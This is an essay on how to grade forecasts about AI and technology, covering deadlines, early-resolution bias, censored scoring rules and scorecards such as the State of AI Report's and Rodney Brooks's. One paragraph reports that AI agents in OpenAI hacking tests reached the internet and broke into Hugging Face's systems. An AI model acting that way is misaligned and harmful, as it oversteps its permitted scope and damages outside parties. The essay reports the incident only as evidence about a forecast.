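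Voters then rejected data centres in large numbers. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's count of 44 successful local measures to restrict them, nearly half in Ohio. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) counts 40 successes in 41 attempts. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes an exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue.

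An issue sways an election only if it changes who wins. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who had called his opponent "the face of data centers", won a Senate seat by 50% to 45.1%. If data centres led about one voter in forty to switch from the Republican to Brown, the issue decided the race. That seems quite possible, but exit polls don't show how people would have voted if data centres had not been an issue, and many of those who cared about them would have chosen the Democrat anyway.

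The survey researchers writing in The Conversation tried to allow for this by adjusting for party, ideology and demographic traits. In their August poll of 1,000 adults, people who opposed data centres were still more likely to favour Democratic candidates after those adjustments. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that it is still difficult to attribute the defeat of particular candidates directly to data centres, because voters connected the issue with electricity bills and the general cost of living. The Week's *Data centers* quotes a different objection from The Washington Post, that voters were "demanding better terms" rather than rejecting data centres as such. That matters little for the grade, since opposition on those terms can still make a candidate lose an election. The prediction now looks more likely to be a hit than a partial, and waiting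 four weeks would have let the forecasters use this evidence.

### Amodei's 90% under a longer window

In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, an even shorter window. Intelligibberish's blog scorecard, *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), recorded that this hadn't happened by September 2025, which is clearly right for code in general.

Because he never said whose code he meant, an extra year would turn the miss into a hit only on some readings. If he meant all the code at Anthropic, including scripts, the forecast came true within the extra year. If he meant Anthropic's production code, the share probably passed 90% between June and September 2026, and a grader would need to know which week to tell whether it met the extended deadline of 10 September. If he meant everybody's code, the forecast would still be a miss.

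On the production count, the wait was 15 to 18 months, or 2.5 to 3 times the six months Amodei allowed. That is a large error for a company planning its hiring in 2025. But a sceptic who said in March 2025 that AI would never write most of a serious company's software would have looked right that September. A year later, the sceptic would have been much further from the truth than Amodei.

His other forecast, that AI may be writing essentially all code within twelve months, came due in March 2026. In the following quarter, Anthropic put AI's share of its production code at just over 80%. Even with the extra time, the forecast hasn't clearly come true yet, and the word "may" makes it hard to grade at all.

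### The objection that anything happens eventually

Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, graded five of his ten predictions for 2025 as right and five as wrong. He had predicted that robotaxis would win a double-digit market share in at least five American cities. They did so in three, and he graded the prediction wrong with the comment "Close, but not quite!" Under the State of AI Report's rules, he could have graded it as partial. He had also predicted the first real AI safety incident, in which an AI system would act on its own goals against its users' wishes. He found no such case in 2025 but wrote that it "will happen eventually."

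Defenders of strict deadlines object to that sentence because no evidence could refute it, and they are right that a forecaster should get no credit for it. Their objection doesn't apply to giving limited credit for an event that arrives within a stated period after the deadline, because most events that were never close will not arrive in that period.

Take two predictions that have both missed a one-year deadline. One concerns an event with a 2% chance of happening in any year, and the other an event with a median wait of 18 months. The chance that each arrives within the next three years is

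$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 0.06 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 2^{-36/18} = 0.75.$$

A grader may be unable to tell the two kinds of prediction apart and think them equally common among the misses. If a miss then comes true in those three years, the grader should be about 93% sure it was of the second kind. With fifty extra years, the chances of coming true rise to 64% for the first kind and nearly 100% for the second, so the grader learns almost nothing about the forecaster from a late arrival. Coming true late is therefore good evidence of foresight when the delay is short, and weaker evidence as the delay grows.

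The State of AI Report's misses also suggest that not every missed prediction eventually comes true. Two of the four misses from the 2018 edition are still not known to have come true, more than seven years after their deadline. Predictions that come true late also can't always be counted as separate successes. The sale of Graphcore fulfilled one prediction and arguably another, but both reflected the same correct judgement that Nvidia's small rivals were weak, so giving full credit for each would reward that judgement twice.

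The safety incident Toews predicted may have come less than a year late. In 2026, during tests of hacking ability at OpenAI, AI agents got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benaich reports that about 700 agents joined the attack after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible, and that some recognised it as unethical and outside their remit. A strict reader could object that the agents were trying to score well on an assigned test and had no goals of their own. If the incident counts, Toews named the right danger and missed the date by months, but the prediction has the same grade on his scorecard as his forecast that Meta would start charging for its Llama models.

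## How checking too soon distorts a forecasting record

Short deadlines make forecasters look too optimistic because late arrivals count as misses. Grading forecasts before their deadlines have passed has the opposite effect. A question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve yes as soon as it happens but can't resolve no until 2030, so before then only people who expected the event can be proved right.

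### Ten questions about 2030

Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster gives each of ten developments a 40% chance of happening before 2030. Two happen by December 2026, and two more happen later but before the deadline. Someone who checks the record in December 2026 finds only two resolved questions, both with the answer yes, so the forecaster's 40% looks far too cautious. In January 2030 the other six questions resolve no, which brings the total to four out of ten and matches the forecast exactly.

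Checking early also favours the wrong forecasters. The table gives the average Brier scores (lower is better) of three forecasters, each of whom used a single probability for all ten questions.

| Probability given | Score in December 2026 (two questions) | Score in January 2030 (ten questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The reckless forecaster has an almost perfect score in 2026 but the worst score in 2030. Counting the eight open questions as "no" in 2026 would not fix this, because two of those events happen later. In 2026, the grader knows only that the eight events have not happened yet, which statisticians call right-censoring.

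### A perfect forecaster who looks miscalibrated

Lehmann named this distortion the surprisingly-early bias and simulated it with 100,000 independent events. Each event had its own bell-shaped distribution of possible dates and a random deadline. An imaginary forecaster knew every distribution and stated the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann checked the forecaster's calibration at ten evenly spaced times. At the first nine, events had happened more often than forecast. The forecasts matched the frequencies only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

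Earthquake forecasts have the same problem. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the agency had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10%. Judging the forecast by Ridgecrest alone would make it look too low, because the forecasts for areas that have stayed quiet can't be graded until 2038. A grader can avoid the wait by assuming that the risk is the same every year. A 10% chance over 30 years then becomes about 4% over the first 11, and the grader can compare such figures with what happened in all the areas, including the quiet ones.

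To see whether the bias matters in practice, Lehmann took 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 yes/no questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that month. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026, which they did about five years before that date. Including the 35 questions raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. It could only raise the frequency, since all 35 events had happened, but the increase is large for 1.7% of the questions. The distortion could be much larger in a record with more long-range questions.

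The remedy is to count a question only after its deadline has passed, even if the answer is known sooner. Metaculus adjusts its public track record for the bias. The rule can delay grading for decades. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerns when an AI system working alone will settle a Millennium Prize Problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its deadline is in 2070, so a strict grader would leave it out until then even if a journal published such a proof next year. But members have also given a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030, and a grader can check that part of the forecast in 2030. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) sets out scores for such partly known outcomes.

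Questions can also stay open past their deadlines because someone has to resolve them. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* reports that the writer of many AI questions on Metaculus said he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks. He had not done so eighteen months later. If people are quicker to record that an event happened than that it didn't, the bias returns even after every deadline has passed.

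Tests of AI forecasters can go wrong in the same way. Researchers often give a language model old questions whose answers are known and ask it to forecast as if from an earlier date. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and only her death could have settled the question sooner. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had resolved early. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test.

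### Impatient forecasters

The surprisingly-early bias makes good forecasts look too low. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) describes an incentive that makes forecasts of many unscheduled events too high.

Their example is a best-of-three series in which Alice has won the first game against Bob. A forecaster states the probability that Alice will win the series and receives a reward, based on a proper scoring rule, as soon as the result is known. Alice can win the series in the second game, but Bob can't win it before the third. A forecaster who prefers to be paid sooner therefore cares more about the case in which Alice wins quickly, and gains by overstating her chances. If $p$ is the true probability that she wins the series, $q$ the probability that she wins it in the second game, and $r$ the extra value of being paid after the second game instead of the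 third, the best probability to report is

$$\frac{p + qr}{1 + qr}.$$

If the players are equally good, $p$ is 0.75 and $q$ is 0.5. A forecaster who values the earlier payment 20% more should report 77%. If the question were whether Bob will win, the same forecaster would gain by reporting too low a probability.

Impatience can also make forecast dates too early. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years, so the true median is five years away. Under a standard rule for scoring whole probability distributions, a forecaster who values a reward about 10% less for each year of waiting does best by giving a median of 3.8 years. The reward can be reputation instead of money. Metaculus awards reputation points soon after a question resolves, and a commentator who predicts a breakthrough gets credit on the day it happens.

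To look for the effect in real forecasts, Hoga and Lehmann read the rules of 2,005 Metaculus questions and sorted them by hand.

| What can become known early | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answer, because the date is fixed | 775 | Will Republicans control the Senate after the 2022 election? |
| Only yes | 798 | Will Emmanuel Macron dissolve the National Assembly before his term ends? |
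| Only no | 197 | Will Germany win the 2018 World Cup? |
| Both, or unclear | 235 | Will Liverpool win the 2021–22 Premier League? |

Hoga and Lehmann left out questions whose deadlines had not passed, so the surprisingly-early bias can't have affected the result. They then took 202 forecasters who had each answered at least 40 questions about events with fixed dates and at least 40 questions that could resolve early, but only as yes. When these forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if its date was fixed and 17.1% of the time if it could come early. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for subject matter and compared each forecaster's two sets of predictions. For events that happened 70% of the time, the adjusted figures imply an average forecast of about 70% if the date was fixed and 79% if the event could come early.

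The gap is good evidence that forecasts of unscheduled events on Metaculus were too high, but weaker evidence that impatience was the cause. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that forecasters on both Metaculus and PredictionBook generally overestimated the chance of a yes. That habit would affect questions with fixed dates too, and those forecasts were nearly calibrated. But people might have a separate habit of expecting wars to end or products to launch sooner than they do, and we can't distinguish that from impatience with this data.

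Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts tended to be too low on questions that could resolve early only as "no", as their theory predicts. But most of those questions were about sports competitions, and the pattern was less clear. A mistaken belief about timing would also cause errors in opposite directions depending on how the question is worded. Someone who wrongly expects a war to end soon will give too high a probability to "it will end by June" and too low a probability to "it will last beyond June".

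The gap also seems too large for impatience alone to explain. By the formula above, a forecaster who believes 70% would report 79% only if they valued the reward for a yes about 60% more than the later reward for a no. Half of the forecasts looked no more than 118 days ahead, and few people are that impatient over a few months. Impatience probably explains part of the gap, and ordinary optimism about timing the rest. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that the effect is larger for long-range forecasts, most of which were not yet due.

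A grader who counts questions before their deadlines can miss that forecasts lean towards dates that are too early. The count includes early yeses but leaves out questions that will resolve no at their deadlines. This raises the measured frequency of events, so forecasts that are too high look closer to correct. Paying every reward at the deadline would remove the formal incentive to predict early dates, but forecasters would still get informal credit as soon as an event they predicted happens.

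### AI questions with and without fixed dates

Counting only the questions that have resolved can make forecasts look much too late. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers an early group of 41 AI questions that asked when some development would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than Metaculus members had predicted. The members' probabilities for all 41 questions implied that between 6 and 16 of the developments should have happened by then. Seven is near the bottom of that range, so the full set gives no sign that the forecasts were too late. On a separate set of 41 yes/no questions, all with deadlines less than a year away, members expected about 17 developments and 11 happened.

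The same test applies to more recent evidence about AI forecasts. Questions about a score or revenue figure on a fixed date avoid the surprisingly-early bias because they get an answer whether progress is fast or slow. A question about when AI will first do something is subject to the bias because it gets an answer only once AI does it.

| Forecast | What settled it | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
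| Three test scores in the 2022 tournament | Fixed date | Too late |
| AI Digest survey, test scores at the end of 2025 | Fixed date | Slightly too late |
| AI Digest survey, revenue at the end of 2025 | Fixed date | Too late |
| AI Digest survey, public concern at the end of 2025 | Fixed date | Too early |
| AI 2027's figures for 2025 | Fixed dates | Too early overall |
| LEAP, 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Fixed date, due this month | Too late if the trend has held |
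| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | The event happened | Too late |
| AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | The event happened | Too late |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | The event happened | Too late |

The pattern also holds among the fixed dates, but it is weaker and has exceptions. Excluding the Olympiad raises the average probability that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave to the AI results only from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average from 24.6% to 30%, so both groups did expect too little. The error was much smaller three years later in the AI Digest survey, where the actual gains on the five tests were on average 15% larger than the median forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the group as about right on test scores.

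Even when predictions have fixed dates, the sample can be skewed by who chooses to make them. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews dated predictions about 2025 and finds that most overestimated what AI would be able to do. It warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

The errors of a decade or more all come from questions that resolved because the event happened. They still count as evidence, but they should be weighed together with similar questions that are still open. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad gold by the time it came. If they had given the same chance to 43 unrelated milestones, one would have been expected to happen by luck alone. Across all its subjects, the tournament still had 134 open questions when the Forecasting Research Institute published its results, and the next group is due to resolve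 in 2030. *Millennium Prize Question* reports that LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance to AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. One in ten events with that probability should happen, and it is too soon to know how many of the other events the panel gave a 10% chance of happening by 2027 will happen.

People who predicted the event correctly need the same scrutiny. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a July 2026 post in which a writer called Myk predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would fall on 21 November, the day mathematicians confirmed the proof. The same post predicts a claimed proof that P equals NP in January 2027 and the fall of Gödel's theorem in February. Anyone scoring Myk today would find one exact hit and no misses, because the other two predictions are not yet due.

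### The Millennium problems as a complete list

The Millennium Prize Problems allow a fairer test because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000, so a grader can count the unsolved ones too. Six were still unsolved in November 2025. The Metaculus page for a question by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, listed forecasts of when problems would be solved, by people or by AI. The median dates were 2052 for the Yang–Mills problem, 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and 2072 for P versus NP.

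If the chance of a solution is the same every year, those medians imply that each problem had a 1.5% to 2.6% chance of being solved in the following year. At about 2% for each of the six, the chance of at least one solution was about 11%. That agrees well with the members' separate median forecast of September 2031 for the next solution to any of the problems. One solution would have been only a mild surprise, but there were two. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed ten weeks later. If the problems were independent, the chance of at least two solutions within about a year was roughly 0.6%.

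The problems were not independent, since an AI system that can solve one is more likely to solve another, so the true figure was higher. Only 21 people had made the forecasts for individual problems. Zvi also cautions that many Metaculus members don't keep their forecasts up to date. The forecast date for the Riemann hypothesis had moved to the 2040s by July 2026 and to about 2035 just before the proof, and an attentive forecaster would probably have named an earlier year. Even so, the forecasts were much too late across the whole list. Choosing mathematics still biases the sample, because the field draws attention now that AI has done so well at it. A complete list of milestones in robotics or medicine, drawn up just as long ago, might give a different answer.

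## How to set deadlines, thresholds and scores

A grader can hold forecasters to their deadlines and still distinguish a near miss from a prediction that never comes close. The simplest way is to ask for a probability at each of several deadlines and score them all.

### Three deadlines instead of one

Suppose forecaster A thinks a development is near and forecaster B doubts it. For each of three dates, both state the probability that it will have happened by then. The development happens in month 15.

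| Deadline | A's probability | B's probability | Happened by then? | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 70% | 10% | No | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Month 24 | 90% | 20% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Month 36 | 95% | 30% | Yes | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Average | | | | 0.17 | 0.38 |

A grader who stops at month 12 will think B is far better. Over all three deadlines A is better, because B was badly wrong twice and A only once. But A was still overconfident about the first year, as its score of 0.49 shows. A reader who had to decide something within twelve months should look only at the first row and prefer B.

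A doesn't gain just because the grader waits longer. If nothing has happened by month 36, A's average is 0.73 and B's is 0.05. This answers the objection that anything happens eventually, because forecasters get credit for later dates only if they gave probabilities for them in advance.

The three scores are correlated because once the event happens, the answer at every later deadline is yes. A single surprise thus affects several scores at once. A comparison of A and B based on one event is weak evidence, however many deadlines it uses.

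### Adding up every deadline

With these three deadlines, it makes no difference whether the event happens in month 13 or month 23. A grader can fix this by adding more deadlines, one for every month or every day. Taken to the limit, this gives the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\int_0^\infty \big(\mathbf{1}\{s \ge t\} - F(s)\big)^2\,ds.$$

Here $F(s)$ is the forecaster's probability that the event happens by time $s$, and $t$ is the arrival time. The term $\mathbf{1}\{s \ge t\}$ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The squared difference is the Brier score for a deadline at $s$, so the integral adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. The score is a length of time, and lower is better. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one date, the score is the number of months between that date and the arrival time.

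The formula breaks down for forecasters who think the event may never happen. If one of them leaves 20% for "never" and the event does happen, every later month adds another 0.04 to the score, without end. Graders can't wait for ever either. Taggart, Loveday and Louis of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology therefore use a version that stops at a fixed date $\tau$ in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*:

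$$\int_0^\tau \big(\mathbf{1}\{s \ge t\} - F(s)\big)^2\,ds.$$

The table applies it to A and B with a cut-off at month 36, assuming each forecaster's probability rises evenly between the stated dates.

| When the event happens | A's score (months) | B's score (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Month 11 | 2.2 | 16.3 |
| Month 13 | 3.0 | 14.7 |
| Month 15 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Month 24 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Not by month 36 | 20.0 | 1.1 |

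Moving the event from month 11 to month 13 raises A's score only slightly, but A's Brier score at the month-12 deadline would rise from 0.09 to 0.49. Longer delays raise A's score much more, and B has the better score if the event comes after about month 22. The average over three deadlines doesn't show this, because A beats B by the same margin whenever the event happens between months 13 and 24.

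### Scoring before the event has happened

The cut-off score is fair because the grader counts everything after the cut-off as "later or never" in both the forecast and the outcome. Scoring only the events that have already happened is unfair, as Taggart and colleagues showed by simulating 10,000 products that break down after an average of six months.

One paper compared several imaginary forecasters. Hannah makes the best possible use of her information. Penny has the same information but expects the last stage before a breakdown to take half as long as it does, so her dates are too early. Omar expects that stage to take three times as long as it does, so his dates are too late. Muli has less information than the others but uses it well.

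| What the grader scores | Hannah | Penny | Omar | Muli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only products that broke down within 4 months | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.84 |
| All products, with a cut-off at 6 months | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| All products, with a cut-off at 12 months | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

After four months, only about a fifth of the products had broken down. A grader who scores only those products ranks Penny first, even though her dates are too early. Hannah comes first, as she should, with a cut-off at either six or twelve months. But Omar beats Muli at six months and loses to him at twelve, so a grader who picks the cut-off after seeing the results can decide which of these two flawed forecasters looks better. Graders should publish the cut-off date before anyone makes a forecast.

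The method also works when most events don't happen before the deadline. Taggart and colleagues used it to compare two systems that forecast when Australian rivers will flood. In more than 81% of cases, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven-day forecast period, but the scores still showed which system was better.

A fixed cut-off assumes that the grader knows when the record will end. But a company may go bankrupt, a statistics office may drop a series, or a forecasting site may cancel a question. The same problem is common in medicine, where patients leave studies before researchers learn what happens to them. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, extend the method to records that end at unpredictable times. Their version of the continuous ranked probability score is

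$$\int_0^y F(s)^2\,ds + \delta\int_y^\infty \frac{G(s)}{G(y)}\,\big(1-F(s)\big)^2\,ds,$$

where $y$ is the time of the event or the end of the record, whichever comes first. $\delta$ is 1 if the grader saw the event and 0 otherwise, and $G(s)$ is the chance that a record lasts beyond time $s$. When the event happens, nobody knows how much longer the record would have lasted, so the formula gives less weight to dates that the record would probably not have reached.

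The grader has to estimate $G$ from the records, not from the forecast under test. In experiments, Jonkers and colleagues found that scores weighted using the forecast itself sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one. They also assume that, given what the forecaster knows about a case, the end of the record gives no further information about when the event happens. A company that stops publishing sales figures because its product is failing breaks this assumption.

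### Why the median works and the average does not

Many forecasters prefer to give a single date. That date should be the median, because graders can't fairly score an average date when there is a cut-off.

Suppose two forecasters each give an event a 90% chance of happening within four years, spread evenly over that time. They disagree only about the remaining 10%. One expects the event to come in year 12 in that case, and the other in year 52. Their average dates are

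$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 12 = 3 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 52 = 7 \text{ years}.$$

If the cut-off is at year 10, the two forecasters expect exactly the same results up to then. A scoring rule that makes 3 years the best answer for one will therefore also make it the best answer for the other, whose honest answer is 7. Both forecasters have a median of about 2.2 years, and nothing that happens after year 10 can change it. The same is true of any date defined by a probability, such as the date by which the event has a 10% chance of happening. If that date falls after the cut-off, the grader records it as "after the cut-off".

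The average is also undefined if the event may never happen, because that outcome has no date to average. The most likely date is an even worse choice, because no scoring rule can reliably reward forecasters for stating it honestly, even when every outcome is known, according to a proof cited by Taggart and colleagues. A grader who wants the median should ask for it, because many people give the most likely date when not told which date to give.

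Measuring errors in months can also mislead graders. When Taggart and colleagues scored average dates by the size of the error, Penny beat Hannah again. The expected size of the error is smallest for the median date, which is earlier than the average when delays have a long tail, so this method favours forecasters whose averages are too early.

### Asking for 10%, 50% and 90% dates

Three dates describe a forecast better than one: the dates by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. If a forecaster names the date $x$ for probability $\alpha$ and the event arrives at time $t$, the penalty is

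$$\alpha\,\max(t-x,\,0) + (1-\alpha)\,\max(x-t,\,0).$$

For a 10% date, the penalty is 0.1 for each month the date falls before the event and 0.9 for each month it falls after. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by choosing a date by which they think the event has only a 10% chance of happening.

For example, a forecaster in January 2027 might give October 2027, January 2029 and January 2033 as the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, with a review in January 2030. If the event happens in July 2029, the 10% date is 21 months too early and adds 2.1 to the penalty, and the 50% date is 6 months too early and adds 3. The 90% date falls after the review, so the grader counts it as January 2030, which is 6 months too late and adds 0.6. The total is 5.7. If the event has not happened by the review, the total is 8.7. A forecaster who gives the event less than a 90% chance of ever happening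 can answer "never" for the last date, which the grader also counts as January 2030.

Surveys of AI researchers already ask for three points. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey that asked half of the respondents for the years by which a milestone had given probabilities of being reached, and the other half for the probabilities that it would be reached by given years. The survey team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers.

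Forecasters give inconsistent answers when asked for the probability of an event by a given year and for the year when it reaches a given probability, although both questions should lead to the same curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the wording affected the answers to every prediction question in an earlier survey, and that previous research did not clearly show which wording gives more accurate forecasts. An organiser can at least expose the inconsistency by showing someone who names 2029 as the 50% date what probability that implies for 2027, so they can decide whether to change one of the answers. The organiser should also keep the wording the same from year to year, because otherwise a change in the answers may reflect only the new question.

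### Grading misses again on fixed dates

Many public scorecards will keep using predictions without probabilities. Graders can still record how late a technology arrives if they announce in advance when they will check again, for example 24, 36 and 60 months after the prediction. They keep the original grade and write the arrival time or "not yet" next to it. After the last check, they make no further changes.

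This would be a small change for the State of AI Report, which already promises never to edit a prediction or quietly revise a verdict. Under that promise, a prediction that comes true late still counts as a miss, but nobody has to record when the event happened. With fixed dates, the graders also wouldn't have to decide case by case which misses deserve another year.

On each date, the graders should look for evidence about every prediction, including obscure ones and correct predictions of no change. They should report separately the share that came true on time, the share that came true up to a year late, and so on. A single score would require a rule for how much credit to give a prediction that comes true late, and the right amount differs between an investor with six years of cash and a company launching a product next spring.

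### Several thresholds and a named source

A threshold causes the same problem as a deadline. If a forecast sets a threshold of 90%, a result of 89% gets the same failing grade as a result of 10%. To fix this, forecasters can set several thresholds and give a probability of reaching each one.

In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the leading American labs on a major leaderboard. It counts this as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on a web development leaderboard in July 2026, but adds that the lead was neither overall nor lasting. The result would have been clearer if the prediction had set three thresholds: first place on a leaderboard for one task, first place overall, and first place overall for three months. The prediction would have met the first threshold, and its grade would not have depended on what "a major leaderboard" means.

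Asking about several levels also shows whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. The probability of reaching an 80% share can't be lower than the probability of reaching a 90% share by the same date, and a forecaster whose answers break this rule needs to revise them. Averaging the Brier scores over all levels and deadlines measures errors in size and timing together.

A forecaster also has to say where the figure will come from. The State of AI Report predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents. Few companies publish such a figure, so the prediction could have failed even if agents had made a tenth of all purchases. Another prediction was about the year's most-watched game on the streaming site Twitch, and the graders used figures for January to September because the year wasn't over. A good question specifies the publication, the table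 and the period, and a second source in case the first stops appearing. For a test of AI ability, it also specifies the version, since METR and others replace their tasks when models get too good at them.

### Demonstration, release and wide use

A forecast should give separate dates for the first working demonstration, the first product on sale and widespread use. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that many bad predictions come from jumping between stages that move at different speeds. He estimates that new research ideas need ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that even software usually takes another twenty years or more to spread, and that technologies that reshape the economy need over fifty years of large-scale use. He first heard a talk in 1987 about a self-driving car on a German motorway.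 Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which he considers tiny compared with the number of cars there.

Brooks bases these figures on his own experience and a few examples, and some AI products have spread much faster. Benaich puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by late summer 2026, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always make the mistake of thinking this time is different. Forecasters on both sides can test their views by setting separate dates for demonstrations and wide use. If Brooks is right, AI forecasts will be much too early for wide use even when they are accurate for demonstrations.

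### A prediction for 2027, rewritten

In October 2026 the State of AI Report published nine predictions for the following year. Some are easy to check, such as the prediction that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. Another prediction consists only of the words ["AGI 2027"]. A third is that some AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after working for customers for a month, with no upgrade to the underlying model. Benaich calls this a practical measure of continual learning, or learning on the job.

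The wording leaves out who runs the test and how many tasks it includes. If there are too few tasks, an agent can seem to improve by luck. Suppose an agent learns nothing and fails 10% of the time both before and after its month of work. If each test has 100 tasks, the number of failures will fall by at least half about 7% of the time. If twenty companies each test such an agent, there is a 78% chance that at least one can announce success. With 400 tasks in each test, the chance for any one company drops below 1%.

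A more precise version might read as follows:

> In a published test, an AI agent that has worked for one paying customer for 30 days fails on at most half as many tasks as a fresh copy of the same agent. Both copies attempt the same set of at least 400 tasks, which come from that customer and are new to both copies. The experienced copy may learn from its work, but the developer may not replace the model. Either the customer, a university or an outside evaluator such as METR runs the test and publishes each copy's number of failures.

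The fresh copy is included because the later tasks might be easier. If nobody publishes such a test, the event counts as not having happened, so forecasters also have to consider whether anyone will run one. The forecast becomes a table of probabilities, and the ones here are invented to show the format.

| Event | By October 2027 | By October 2028 | By October 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: 25% fewer failures | 65% | 80% | 90% |
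| Demonstration: 50% fewer failures | 35% | 55% | 75% |
| Demonstration: 75% fewer failures | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Release: an agent on general sale has 50% fewer failures in tests at three customers | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Wide use: a quarter of large American companies use such an agent, according to a survey named in advance | 1% | 5% | 25% |

Suppose the first test to show 25% fewer failures appears in June 2027 and the first to show a halving appears in March 2028. The original prediction would count as a miss. In the table, the forecaster's average Brier score for the halving is 0.13, while a sceptic who had given it 5%, 10% and 20% would score 0.48. Readers in October 2027 would also know from the June result that agents had learned something on the job, which they couldn't tell from a grade of "miss" alone.

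### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has run a long-term scorecard of this kind since 1 January 2018, when he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Each prediction has one or more of three labels: NET (no earlier than a given year), BY (by a given year) and NIML (not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050). When a prediction's date passes, he marks the prediction accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

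Brooks's predictions have several of the features described above. He gave separate dates for driverless taxis in 10 and in 50 large American cities. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, he named 2026 as the earliest year for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. No such demonstration has happened yet, so Brooks can already warn in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the two product dates are in danger. He also tracks electric car sales with a named report published every few weeks.

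In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall. Many readers had found them very pessimistic in 2018. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and people on Twitter called him a pessimist. The share was below 8.5% in the first nine months of 2025.

That prediction counts as accurate, which shows a weakness of the NET label. A NET prediction fails only if the event comes before the named year, so grading it can show that the date was too late but never that it was too early. Someone who says "no earlier than 2027" about something that happens in 2060 still counts as correct. A one-year deadline has the opposite fault, because it can't show that a date was too late. Adding a BY date to a NET date would catch forecasts that are too early, but only one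 of Brooks's 18 predictions about cars has both. His prediction for frequent tourist flights to the edge of space also had both, NET 2022 and BY 2026. The NET date was right, but the BY date was too early because one company is still building its new spacecraft and the other paused its flights for two years.

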